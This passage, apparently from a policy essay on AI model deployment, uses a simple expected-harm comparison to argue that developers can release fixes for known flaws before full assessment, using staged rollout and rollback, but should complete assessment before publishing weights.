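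Waiting for a full assessment also prolongs the harm from the known flaw. Let *h* be that harm per week, *p* the chance that the fix causes a new problem that quick tests miss, and *H* the weekly harm from that problem. If a full assessment would catch the problem, releasing the fix during the assessment avoids *h* each week but adds an expected weekly harm of *pH*. Early release is therefore better when *h* is greater than *pH*.

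If one fix in ten goes wrong and the new problem is five times as harmful as the old flaw, *pH* is half of *h*, and the developer should release the fix early. If the new problem is 20 times as harmful, *pH* is twice *h*, and the developer should wait. Nobody has good estimates of *p* or *H* for frontier models, but keeping the old version ready reduces the harm from a bad fix because the developer can reverse it quickly.

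This favours a shorter wait for fixes that add no new abilities, but not a narrower set of tests. The developer could run all its automated tests before release, send the fix to a small share of users, and complete the slower expert tests within a few weeks. The modest cost of Xu and Wu's test calls suggests that computing need not be a major obstacle. If a developer publishes a model's weights, it should finish the full assessment first, because it cannot recall downloaded copies if the fix proves harmful.
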